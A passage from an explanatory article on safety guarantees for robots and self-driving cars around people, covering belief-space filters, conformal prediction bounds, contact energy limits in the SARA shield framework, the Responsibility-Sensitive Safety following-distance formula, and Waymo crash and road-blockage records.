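A belief-space safety filter puts these updates inside the game. *Belief-space* means that the state includes the robot's probabilities for each hypothesis about the person, as well as everyone's position and speed. The filter solves a version of the Isaacs equation in which the person may choose only from

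$$\hat{U}(z) = \bigcup_{\theta:\ b(\theta)\,\ge\,\epsilon} U_\theta$$

Here *z* is the combined state, *θ* is a hypothesis such as "pedestrian" or "Segway rider", and *b*(*θ*) is its current probability. *U*<sub>θ</sub> contains the actions a person of that type could take. The filter guards against every hypothesis whose probability is at least *ε*, which Hu sets at 0.2 for the type of road user.

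Suppose a robot starts by giving the two hypotheses equal probability, and each observation is three times as likely if the person is on foot. The probability of "rider" falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after one observation and to 0.1 after two, when the filter drops that hypothesis. In the earlier example, the required clearance would fall from 10.3 m to 3.1 m. If she then began to move more like a rider, the probability would rise and the filter would bring the hypothesis back.

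The game accounts for such reversals. Its worst-case person can deceive the robot by behaving ambiguously and then exploiting its uncertainty, and a state counts as safe only if the robot can handle this deception too. In one simulated trial from *Deception Game*, the person alternated between moving like a pedestrian and moving like a rider. The car steered left, and her response showed that she was a pedestrian, so the car could then safely pass in front of her.

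The proof depends on one assumption about the robot's learning. Whatever the person does next must fit at least one hypothesis that the robot has not dropped. *Deception Game* tests this assumption in a simplified road crossing with only five state variables, small enough to solve accurately on a grid. Each figure comes from 1,000 trials:

| What the car guards against | Failures when the assumption holds | Failures when it doesn't | Average time when it holds |
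|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most probable hypothesis | 11% | 16.4% | 4.5 s |
| All hypotheses not yet dropped, ignoring future learning | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.2 s |
| All hypotheses not yet dropped, including future learning | 0% | 3.3% | 4.7 s |
| Every hypothesis, always | 0% | 0% | 6.3 s |

Including future learning removed the failures that came from dropping a hypothesis too early, and the car was almost as fast as the most optimistic one. But in the trials that broke the assumption, where people took actions that fitted only hypotheses with a probability as low as 0.05, the car failed about once in 30. A car that planned for the full worst case took a third longer but never failed.

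Realistic problems are too large to solve this way. Hu's main example has 18 variables, including nine possible destinations for the person, so a neural network approximates *V*. In 1,000 simulated trials against an adversarial opponent, the belief-space filter kept the car safe in 94.3 per cent and completed the task in 99.8 per cent. For a filter that used only the physical state, the figures were 77.7 and 37.6 per cent.

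The completion figures seem to include runs that ended in failure, since more runs were "completed" than safe. *Deception Game* reports the same two safety rates for the same scenario and counts failures and timeouts together. By that count, the belief-space filter finished safely and in time in 94.1 per cent of runs, and the physical filter in 15.4 per cent.

The more cautious physical filter crashed more often, but this does not refute worst-case proofs, because that filter was a neural approximation, like the belief-space filter. The exact worst-case filter in the smaller problem had no failures. The physical filter's network may have learned the wrong value for some states, or some trials may have started where no controller could guarantee safety. Hu's result is a good reason to prefer the belief-space filter when an exact solution isn't feasible, but it doesn't make that filter provably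 safe.

### Bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction can put a number on how often such a system fails without a detailed model of why people move as they do. In its simplest form, designers record many walks and note the largest gap between the predicted and actual position in each. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

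where *n* is the number of walks and *α* is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 99 walks and *α* = 0.05, *k* is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.40 m, the robot draws a circle with a radius of 0.40 m around each predicted position and stays out of it. The next person will remain inside her circles for the whole walk with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

If the new walk comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 errors, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

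Hu applies the same idea to the complete system of car, filter and opponent. The calculation extends the failure-free test for neural filters described earlier to cases in which some runs fail. If *k* of *N* simulated runs fail, the true failure rate is at most *ε* with confidence 1 − *β*, provided that

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^{i} (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta$$

The *ε* and *β* here are different from the threshold and the model confidence above. The sum is the probability of seeing *k* or fewer failures if the true rate were *ε*. When this probability is tiny, the true rate is very unlikely to be as high as *ε*.

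Hu ran 20,000 simulated encounters of ten seconds each and set *β* to 0.00001. The car failed in 438 of them, or 2.19 per cent. The formula adds a margin for sampling error and gives an upper limit of 2.66 per cent on the failure rate, so the certified safety level is 97.34 per cent.

In 475 of these runs, the opponent did something that the robot's inference had ruled out, and 338 of those runs were unsafe. Most of the failures therefore came from wrong beliefs about the person. Designers could compensate by shrinking the safe set everywhere, and Hu reached 98.7 per cent this way. However, the car must then be more cautious even where its inference works well.

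His alternative is to avoid situations where the inference is likely to fail. He trained a classifier on a million simulated starting states to predict whether the inference would hold throughout an encounter. In a separate test, the classifier rejected 4.67 per cent of starting states. Hu then ran 20,000 new simulations from accepted states, which he calls the trusted inference region. Of these simulations, 107 failed, and the certified level rose to 99.21 per cent.

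This figure applies only to encounters that start in the trusted region. In other encounters, the car has to hand control back to a human driver or switch to a more conservative filter, and safety depends on how well that works. Even in the trusted region, 99.21 per cent is far from a guarantee in the earlier sense, because it would allow up to about eight failures in 1,000 encounters with this opponent. Real pedestrians are seldom so hostile, and Hu expects fewer failures with less aggressive people.

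The bound holds for one distribution of behaviour, here that of one simulated opponent. Hu trained this opponent to exploit the car, but it may not have found the most dangerous behaviour. In *Deception Game*, a similar opponent caused the physical filter to fail in 22.3 per cent of trials when the simulation restricted its actions, but in only 8.1 per cent when it had more freedom. An optimal opponent would never do worse with more freedom, so this result suggests that such training can miss the most dangerous behaviour.

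The robot can also change how people behave. Suppose designers record pedestrians around a slow robot, calculate a radius of 0.40 m, and then use it to let the robot drive faster and closer. Pedestrians may start to swerve or hesitate, which makes their positions harder to predict. The recorded errors then no longer represent the new ones, so more than 5 per cent of people may leave their circles. Hu assumes that the filter does not change the distribution of encounters, and he acknowledges that the guarantee may fail if it does. In Lu and colleagues' real room, people often adjusted their walking to the robot.

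Interaction-aware methods are meant to address this circularity. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) adds a margin to the radius before the robot changes its behaviour. For instance, if the designers can show that the change will shift people's positions by no more than 0.15 m, they would raise the radius from 0.40 to 0.55 m, deploy the new behaviour, and repeat. The probability then applies to the new behaviour too, but only if the limit on people's reactions is correct. A limit based on recorded reactions may be too low, because a person frightened by a robot may react more strongly than anyone the designers have recorded.

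*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) alternates between planning the robot's path and recalculating the error bounds for people who respond to that path. It achieved a good balance of efficiency and social behaviour in simulated crowds, but its developers have not yet tested it with real ones. There may also be no path that satisfies the bounds, which is the freezing robot problem again. The developers propose adjusting the permitted failure probability when this happens. If that means raising it whenever the robot is stuck, the guarantee would be weakest in the densest crowds.

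### When a person leaves the narrowed set

The main objection to these methods is that people are most likely to act outside the narrowed set in an emergency, which is also the case for assuming the worst. In Hu's simulations, 71 per cent of runs were unsafe when the inference failed, compared with about 0.5 per cent when it held.

Most of the designs can fall back on greater caution, but a fallback that starts late may not restore the guarantee. Suppose the example robot uses the measured limits and drives at 1 m/s towards a woman standing still 1.5 m away, which is safe under those limits. If she suddenly runs at the robot at 2 m/s, it can return to the full worst-case model at once and brake as hard as possible, but she still reaches it after about half a second, while it is moving at almost 0.7 m/s. The full worst-case model would have required a separation of 3.1 m, and she was only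 1.5 m away when the robot switched to it.

A robot would have to stay inside the worst-case safe set all the time for its return to the full worst-case guarantee to be certain, and it would then be no freer than before. A designer who wants more freedom has to accept that some human behaviour will make the fallback fail.

Fallbacks can still help. Tian and colleagues' monitor avoided every collision with the distracted driver, while the version without a confidence estimate did not. That driver ignored the robot from the beginning, so the monitor had time to detect the problem. A fallback works well when a person departs from the model early, but badly when they behave normally until the last half-second. Hu's check takes place at the start of an encounter, so the car chooses the more conservative filter while it still has room to use it, but the person may change their behaviour after the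 check.

The objection is also weaker for systems that are too large for an exact solution, because the full worst case loses its guarantee there as well. *Deception Game* compares the two neural filters against four kinds of simulated person:

| Simulated person | Failures, belief-space filter | Failures, full worst-case filter |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to a goal with some random error | 0.5% | 5.2% |
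| Adversarial, but not trained to deceive | 1% | 7.4% |
| Deceptive, within the inferred set | 5.7% | 22.3% |
| Deceptive, free to leave the inferred set | 36.4% | 8.1% |

The narrower belief-space filter was safer against most opponents, but much less safe against one who could take actions excluded by its assumptions. Most people crossing a road behave more like the opponent in the first row than the one in the last, so this filter would probably cause fewer accidents on an ordinary day. But when engineers can compute a small robot's worst case exactly, using the narrower filter means giving up a guarantee they could have kept.

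## Allowing contact that does no harm

The methods in the previous section try to keep a moving robot from touching anyone. Power and force limiting instead lets the robot touch a person if the contact does no harm. Designers then depend less on predicting where the person will be, but they have to know how hard the robot can hit someone without hurting them.

Some jobs are hard to do without allowing contact. A robot that helps someone into a jacket has to bring the armhole over her hand and up to her shoulder, and the armhole is only a little wider than her arm. If the robot must stay out of every place her arm could be, it may find no path and freeze.

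### Dressing a person

Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, count a robot as safe if it either avoids the person or would touch her only gently. They define a gentle touch by a limit on what they call the impact potential:

$$\Omega = \frac{(1+e)\,\|v_R - v_H\|}{1/m_R + 1/m_H} \ \le\ \Omega_{\max}$$

Here *v*<sub>R</sub> and *v*<sub>H</sub> are the velocities of the robot and the person's hand, and *m*<sub>R</sub> and *m*<sub>H</sub> are their masses. *e* is 0 if they don't bounce apart and 1 if they bounce perfectly. Ω is the momentum that the collision would transfer. With illustrative masses of 4 kg and 2 kg, no bounce, and a limit on Ω of 1 kg·m/s, the two velocities may differ by up to 0.75 m/s. The robot can therefore touch a fast-moving hand as long as the robot moves at nearly the same velocity as the hand.

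The robot predicts how the person's hand will move using a Gaussian process learned from recordings. From the current positions of the hand and robot, the Gaussian process predicts the hand's next step and gives a standard deviation *σ* for each prediction. The planner allows for errors of up to *βσ* in every direction. It chains these predictions together to compute two ellipsoids for each future moment, one containing the hand's possible positions and the other its possible velocities.

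At each moment, the robot must either stay outside the position ellipsoid or keep Ω below the limit for every velocity in the velocity ellipsoid. A large position ellipsoid therefore no longer blocks the sleeve. But in the example above, if her velocity could differ from the best estimate by more than 0.75 m/s in any direction, no robot velocity would pass the contact test, and the robot would have to avoid her.

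Every plan must also end with the robot at rest. If the robot doesn't find a new plan in time, it can then finish the old one and stop, like the arm in the jigsaw study.

Li and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the person stays safe for as long as the robot operates. Many other methods guarantee this only for each step separately, so the total risk can grow over time. The proof assumes that a stopped robot never hurts the person, and that her movement follows a smooth, fixed pattern that depends only on where she and the robot are. Her movement must stay smooth even when the robot touches her, so the guarantee may not hold if she flinches. The researchers call this a strong assumption but consider it reasonable for a slow robot controlled to yield on contact.

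They first tested the planner in simulation with 15 kinds of human behaviour, including moving towards or away from the robot. No unsafe collisions occurred, whether or not the planner allowed gentle contact. The robot reached its goal in significantly fewer steps when contact was allowed, and a limit of 0.6 saved more steps than a limit of 0.3. But planning each step took longer because the computer had to predict velocities as well as positions.

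A real robot then put a sleeveless jacket on one woman. Its gripper had to stay within 8 cm of her arm. The robot finished in 29.30 seconds with the planner that allowed gentle contact and in 223.52 seconds with the one that had to avoid all contact. With the second planner, the robot did not freeze permanently, probably because it kept collecting data about her movements until the ellipsoids were small enough to leave a path.

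These times come from a single run of each planner with one person, so the sevenfold difference shows little about what other people would experience. The guarantee also does not strictly cover the robot that dressed her, because Li and colleagues set *β* to 2 in their experiments. The values in the proof would have made the robot too cautious to complete its tasks.

### From pain tests to speed limits

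Factories use separate contact limits for different parts of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace these limits to two sources. The main one is a study in which University of Mainz researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person began to feel pain. The other is an earlier set of recommendations from Germany's accident insurers, meant to keep the risk of minor injury low.

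Both sources deal with slow, sustained pressure, but a moving robot usually hits a person first and presses afterwards. People can tolerate more force if it lasts only a moment. The 2016 technical specification on collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066, therefore allowed at least twice as much force and pressure for contacts shorter than half a second as for sustained contact. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO moved these methods unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2 in 2025.

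A force limit restricts the total push on a body part. A pressure limit restricts the force per unit of area, which matters when the robot touches someone with a small, hard part. To turn either limit into a maximum speed for the robot, engineers first convert it into energy. They treat the body's tissue as a spring of stiffness *k*, which stores the following energy when the force reaches its limit:

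$$U_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}$$

Doubling the permitted force quadruples the permitted energy. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the robot may then move twice as fast. The allowance for brief contacts therefore at least doubles the permitted speed.

Not all of a robot's energy goes into the tissue, because a free body part moves away. Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 3 kg moves at 1 m/s and hits a body part of 1 kg. It starts with 1.5 J. When the tissue is most compressed, robot and body part are moving together at 0.75 m/s, with 1.125 J between them, so the tissue has absorbed the remaining 0.375 J. In general, it absorbs

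$$\Delta K = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}\, v^2$$

where *v* is the speed at which they meet. If the body part is against a table and cannot move, it behaves as if its mass were infinite. The formula then becomes the familiar *E* = ½*mv*², and all 1.5 J goes into the tissue.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* takes its limit for a blunt blow to the hand, 0.49 J, from the final draft of the 2025 standard. In one of its experiments, the robot arm had an effective mass of 4.261 kg at the point of contact. If all of the arm's energy went into the hand, its maximum speed would be

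$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2E}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.49}{4.261}} = 0.48\ \text{m/s}$$

The same calculation gives the following speeds for other parts of the body:

| Body part | Energy limit, blunt contact | Maximum speed at 4.261 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Hand | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Forearm | 1.3 J | 0.78 m/s |
| Upper arm | 1.5 J | 0.84 m/s |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 0.87 m/s |

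A hand that is free to move, with an effective mass of 0.6 kg, would absorb only part of the energy. The arm could hit it at 1.37 m/s and stay within the same limit, according to the formula for two moving masses.

The arm in the jigsaw study moved at up to 0.43 m/s. If it had the same effective mass and no sharp parts, it would carry 0.39 J of kinetic energy and could keep working at full speed with a participant's hand in its path, but it would still have to slow down near her face. *Learning body models* (2022) describes a simple way to combine separation with contact limits. The robot moves at full speed until someone comes within a set distance, then slows to a speed at which contact would be acceptable, and stops only if the person's head comes too close.

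### Free impact and clamping

SARA shield, the 2024 framework's controller, makes these decisions for each part of the robot and each part of the body. It uses the same verification cycle as Pereira and colleagues' controller, but if the reachable sets of the arm and the person overlap, it runs two more checks before deciding whether to reject the movement. It first works out whether the robot could trap the person, then checks the robot's kinetic energy against the limit for that kind of contact.

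A person's hand can be trapped against a table only if it can reach the table, the gap between the table and the robot is no wider than the hand's thickness, and some part of the robot is moving towards the table. If the controller can rule out any of these conditions, it treats a possible collision as a free impact. It makes similar checks for pinching between two parts of the robot. If both hands might be in the gap, it uses their combined thickness. The designers have to tell the controller where every table, wall or other fixed object is.

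Whether the hand is free or trapped matters most for tools with edges. The framework's limit for an edge hitting the hand is 0.375 J if the hand is free and 0.02 J if it is trapped. For a moving mass of 4.261 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of 0.42 m/s and 0.10 m/s. An arm holding such a tool could therefore move at the higher speed above the table but would have to slow to the lower one as it came down, where it could trap a hand against the surface.

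To compare SARA shield with other methods, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary robot. They then simulated how much of its own work the arm would have completed in the same time. The table shows this amount for an arm with a blunt tool, as a percentage of what it would have completed without a safety controller.

| Method | Work completed | Proven safe under the framework's assumptions |
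|---|---|---|
| Stops if anyone is within 1.17 m of its base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceeds 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Verified speed and separation monitoring | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slows to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | No |
| Limits contact speed, assuming the person stands still | 83.4% | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

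With SARA shield, the arm completed 56 per cent more work than with verified speed and separation monitoring. The recorded people could not react to the simulated arm, but a trial on a real robot gave similar figures of 93.7 and 55.9 per cent. The advantage makes sense because an arm that is allowed to touch people has to stop in far fewer situations.

Distinguishing free contact from clamping raised the arm's output from 82.3 to 92.6 per cent, which is harder to explain. The framework's limits for blunt contact are the same in both cases, so the distinction should have made no difference with a blunt tool. Some other setting in the simulation may be responsible.

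The two methods limited to 0.25 m/s lack a proof because the final draft of the 2025 standard treats any contact below that speed as safe. The framework's developers object that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits at 0.25 m/s, and that a sharp tool can injure someone even on a light robot. With an effective mass of 4.261 kg, a robot moving at 0.25 m/s has 0.13 J of kinetic energy, which exceeds the limit for the face.

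The researchers also checked that the real arm stayed within its limits. They had it press tools of four shapes against a measuring device that imitates different parts of the body, and no reading exceeded the permitted force. In a second test, the arm struck a pendulum, and the height of the swing never indicated more than the permitted energy. These tests support the controller's calculations, but they cannot show that the limits are right for people.

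The proof covers the initial blow but not the pressure that follows if a hand is trapped. In the tests, a separate force sensor made the arm react within a tenth of a second. Designers who use SARA shield would need to add such a reaction and show that it is reliable.

### When the person hits the robot

SARA shield allows for a person approaching at 1.6 m/s when it predicts where she could be. It calculates the energy of a collision using the robot's speed but not hers, because it assumes that she does not move into a harmful contact.

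Suppose the arm is moving at 0.48 m/s and a worker swings her free hand towards it at 1.6 m/s. They meet at 2.08 m/s, and her hand absorbs about 1.14 J, more than twice the limit. Even if the arm were standing still, her hand would absorb 0.67 J, which is still above the limit. No robot can keep every collision below the limit if people may hit it as hard as they like, so the designers have to exclude some collisions from the guarantee.

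Passive safety does not count collisions with a robot at rest, but with SARA shield the robot may still be moving when a person hits it, and its speed adds to the person's. The dressing planner's formula, by contrast, uses the difference between the person's velocity and the robot's, so it accounts for the person's movement towards the robot, provided that the person's velocity stays inside the predicted ellipsoid.

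### Different bodies and sharper tools

Participants in the Mainz study were healthy adults, but many people who need help getting dressed are old, ill or disabled. A force that barely hurts a healthy volunteer might bruise someone with fragile skin. Pagliarani and colleagues give the more extreme example of a robot working near a premature baby's head, where a safety claim would need evidence from premature babies. They argue that a safety claim should name the intended users. The framework's developers report that the results of pain studies differ widely even for blunt contact with healthy people.

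Body size also affects the clamping check. A thicker arm can get stuck in a wider gap, so SARA shield uses body measurements that cover 95 per cent of people. Someone has to tell the system when an unusually large person is working beside the robot, or it may classify a trapped arm as free.

Sharp tools can injure with less force because they concentrate it on a smaller area. If the contact area shrinks to a tenth, the same pressure limit allows a tenth of the force. With the same tissue stiffness, the permitted energy falls to a hundredth and the permitted speed to a tenth. The framework cites laboratory tests in which ISO's limits were too high to prevent skin damage when a sharp or edged object trapped the tissue, so it uses limits from those tests for sharp tools.

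In a free impact, a wedge-shaped tool is allowed to hit the hand with 2.0 J, but a blunt one with only 0.49 J. The limits differ because they reflect different definitions of harm. The wedge's limit comes from experiments that looked for damage in substitutes for human skin, while the blunt tool's limit is based on the point where people begin to feel pain. A worker hit by the wedge at its limit might therefore be in considerable pain without being cut. A designer who wants to rule out pain would need lower limits for the wedge.

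### When a harmless touch frightens

A touch that causes no pain can still be frightening. Volunteers in a pain study know that someone is about to press on their arm, but a worker reaching for a screw may not expect a robot to bump her from the side. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a fast approach at close range can startle people, so the worker may flinch before the robot touches her.

Neither contact method comes with a user study of how its permitted touches feel. The framework's collision tests used instruments, and Li and colleagues left a full user study of robot-assisted dressing for later. The nearest evidence is the jigsaw study, where the arm avoided contact and people still felt safer when it stopped further away. An arm allowed to pass them more quickly and touch them would probably make many of them more uneasy, at least at first.

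Help with dressing may be different, because the person has asked for it and expects the robot to touch her. Brushing against her forearm is part of the task, and a robot that keeps backing away could unsettle her more than one that continues. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that robots signal intended contact early enough for people to respond. They also point to research on touch sensors that can help a robot distinguish intended contact from an accidental collision.

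Designers could also make touches gentler by keeping the robot well below its energy limit. If the arm from the earlier calculation approached a hand at 0.24 m/s instead of 0.48, it would carry a quarter of the permitted energy. A study could compare these two speeds, with and without a warning before each touch, to find out whether people care more about the force or the surprise.

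## Cautious self-driving cars

No car could use the full worst-case human model on an ordinary street. For illustration, a car might need half a second to react and then brake at 8 m/s², with a woman standing on the pavement 2 m from its path. If she might step out at 2 m/s at any moment, she could be in front of the car in one second. Passive safety would then limit the car to 4 m/s, about 14 km/h, while passing her. If she stood 1 m away, she could be there before the car began to brake, so it couldn't pass her at any speed. This example leaves out oncoming drivers, any of whom could swerve across the centre line.

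Three researchers at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, point out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that even this much caution would not rule out every crash (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). On a busy motorway, a car surrounded by others cannot stop them from hitting it. It could avoid such positions only by staying parked. The researchers observe that human drivers manage because they make reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do. The law expects much the same under the "duty of care", which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

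Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns one interpretation of that duty into formulas. It guards only against behaviour within stated limits and has five rules. A car must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly. It must wait for others to yield, even when it has the right of way. It must take care where visibility is poor, and it must avoid any accident it can without causing another.

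Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also wanted cars to be useful in traffic, so they rejected the idea that a careful car should never make anyone else adjust. A car following that rule could change lanes only when this disturbed no one around it. In dense traffic, it would wait indefinitely and hold up the cars behind.

### The minimum following distance

When one car follows another, RSS requires a gap of at least

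$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\,\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

- *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- *ρ* is the rear car's response time.
- *a*<sub>max,accel</sub> is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- *a*<sub>min,brake</sub> is the least it will brake afterwards.
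- *a*<sub>max,brake</sub> is the hardest the front car will brake.
- The plus sign means that the gap is zero if the expression is negative.

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop if it was speeding up when the front car began to brake. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers before stopping.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates by at most 2 m/s² until then, and brakes by at least 5 m/s² afterwards. It covers 12.75 m before it starts to brake and 67.6 m while braking, a total of 80.35 m. The required gap depends on how hard the designers assume the front car might brake. The last column shows how much traffic one lane could carry at these gaps if every car were 4.5 m long.

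| Assumed limit on the front car's braking | Its stopping distance | Required gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 52.1 m | 28.3 m | 2,700 |
| 9 m/s² | 34.7 m | 45.6 m | 1,800 |
| No limit | 0 m | 80.4 m | 1,100 |

Raising the assumed limit on the front car's braking from 6 to 9 m/s² adds 17 m to the required gap, although neither car has changed. With no limit, the rear car must keep enough distance to stop as if the front car were already stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this does not allow traffic to flow normally.

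If the designers assume that the car in front brakes at no more than 6 m/s² and it brakes at 9, the proof no longer holds. In the worst case that the formula allows for the rear car, it would hit the stationary car at about 13 m/s. But if the rear car had been holding a steady speed and could also brake at 9 m/s², it would stop with almost 16 m to spare. Pessimistic assumptions about the rear car sometimes make up for optimistic ones about the other driver.

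The proof is by induction, as it was for the robot arm. Once the gap becomes too small, the rear car may take up to its response time to react. It must then brake at a rate of at least *a*<sub>min,brake</sub> until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car must not start moving while the gap is too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of this car-following rule in a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument.

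A car surrounded by traffic can work out a limit on its acceleration for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest one. This keeps the calculation fast, and it works because the rules never require a car to speed up for one neighbour while braking for another.

When two cars approach each other head-on on a narrow road, RSS defines the gap between them as safe if both can stop within it, and it assumes that the car on the wrong side will brake harder. The guarantee therefore holds only if the other driver brakes too.

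### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits, since they determine what each road user may assume about everyone else. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) treats setting them as a social choice. RSS forbids aggressive driving but permits assertive driving, and the line between the two depends on what a particular society accepts.

The engineering association IEEE has tried to standardize such assumptions. In *Overview of P2846* (2022), a presentation on the draft standard, the IEEE working group asks whether designers should allow for someone who might jump into the road at any moment, or only for what is reasonably foreseeable based on experience. The final standard, IEEE 2846-2022, uses reasonable foreseeability. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that designers must consider in their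 safety models. When one car follows another, for example, designers must assume something about how hard the front car may brake.

The companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to choose values for the assumptions, update them as a situation develops, and check them against how the safety model then behaves (IEEE, 2024). A car's safety model might reasonably make weaker assumptions about a child chasing a ball towards the kerb than about an adult reading a menu in a restaurant window. IEEE also warns that following its recommended practice does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

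The term "reasonably foreseeable" still leaves open how much behaviour to exclude. Liu and colleagues' pedestrian model missed only about one in 80 samples of real walking, but a car in a city may pass thousands of people in a day, so even a model this thorough would miss many of them. A designer who reports the miss rate at least lets a regulator see how much the proof leaves out.

### Free of blame but still in a crash

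A car that follows RSS can still crash. If a drunk driver rams it at a junction, its passengers may be badly hurt, even though the car did nothing wrong. The assumed limits also affect who counts as blameless. In the example above, a car that keeps a 28.3 m gap has obeyed the formula even if it runs into a car that braked at 9 m/s².

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this limit on their guarantee, but say that no guarantee for a car on a shared road could be stronger. They also want the car to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, and the fifth rule requires it, when it safely can, to avoid a crash that would have been someone else's fault. They add that there would be no accidents if everyone followed the rules and stayed within the assumed limits, which is true of the model but doesn't help much while most drivers are human.

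Crash records offer some evidence that careful cars also avoid some crashes caused by other drivers' mistakes. *Rise of the machines*, a study that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published in July 2026, compared human drivers with the driverless cars of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40 per cent less often. People usually blame the rear driver for such crashes, so the larger reduction was in crashes for which the robotaxi would usually be blamed, but those usually blamed on the other driver also fell.

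The second figure is evidence against the common worry that cautious cars brake unexpectedly and get hit from behind, though some of the remaining rear-end crashes may have happened that way. The figures also don't test RSS, which came from Mobileye, not Waymo.

### What the crash rates cover

The study by IIHS, an independent American non-profit, is especially useful because much of what the public knows about robotaxis comes from the companies that run them. Its researchers analysed 736 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these per mile than human drivers in the same areas, 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, and 85 per cent fewer crashes involving no other vehicle.

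The advantage varied widely between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it had slightly more, although the researchers considered the sample there small. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

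An earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. It calculated the human rates from police reports and state mileage figures, and compared 11 types of crash separately. The breakdown matters because a car that avoids hundreds of scrapes with parked vehicles may still be bad at junctions.

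Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted in 2017 that mileage could prove a car safe. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a car would need to drive 30 million miles to be tested against that rate, and 30 billion miles to be tested against a rate a thousand times lower. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is enough to compare rates of ordinary crashes, which are much more frequent than deaths, but it is less than 1% of the 30 billion miles needed to test for the lower fatality rate.

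They also objected that any change to the driving software restarts the count. This applies here because the IIHS data end in December 2024, and Waymo's cars were driving noticeably more assertively by late 2025. The independent crash figures therefore describe the earlier, more cautious cars. They don't show how much of the advantage came from caution, since some of it could also come from a computer never driving drunk or falling asleep.

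Crash rates also leave out harm that happens without a crash, such as when a robotaxi stops across a street and delays an ambulance.

### Why robotaxis block the road

Robotaxis stopped in awkward places from the start. By August 2023, San Francisco had received reports of almost 600 incidents in which driverless cars stopped unexpectedly. The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) describes this as probably a fraction of the real number. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* counts at least 68 cases in the city fire department's memos in which cars from Waymo and its then rival Cruise interfered with emergency crews or behaved in a way that worried them.

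The harm from any single delay is hard to establish. Some people suspected that a Cruise car had contributed to a crash victim's death by delaying his ambulance. Two emergency physicians told Understanding AI that a one-minute delay was unlikely to have mattered with injuries as severe as his.

The clearest example of caution causing a blockage came on a Saturday in December 2025, when a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed and cars waited in the road.

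Suppose 20 remote workers each need half a minute to answer a car's request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. The cars ask because they are planning cautiously, but the wait is long because there are too few workers to answer. These numbers are invented, but any check that needs a person has a limit of this kind.

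Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, citing *WIRED*, puts the number of stranded cars at over a thousand. Most moved again after a few minutes, but emergency services had to remove about 60 by hand. Some cars were also blocking one another. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society suggests that this is hard to resolve if the software and remote staff treat every car as independent, because one car may have to move before another can. Checking each neighbour separately, as RSS does, can prevent collisions, but it doesn't ensure that anyone gets through.

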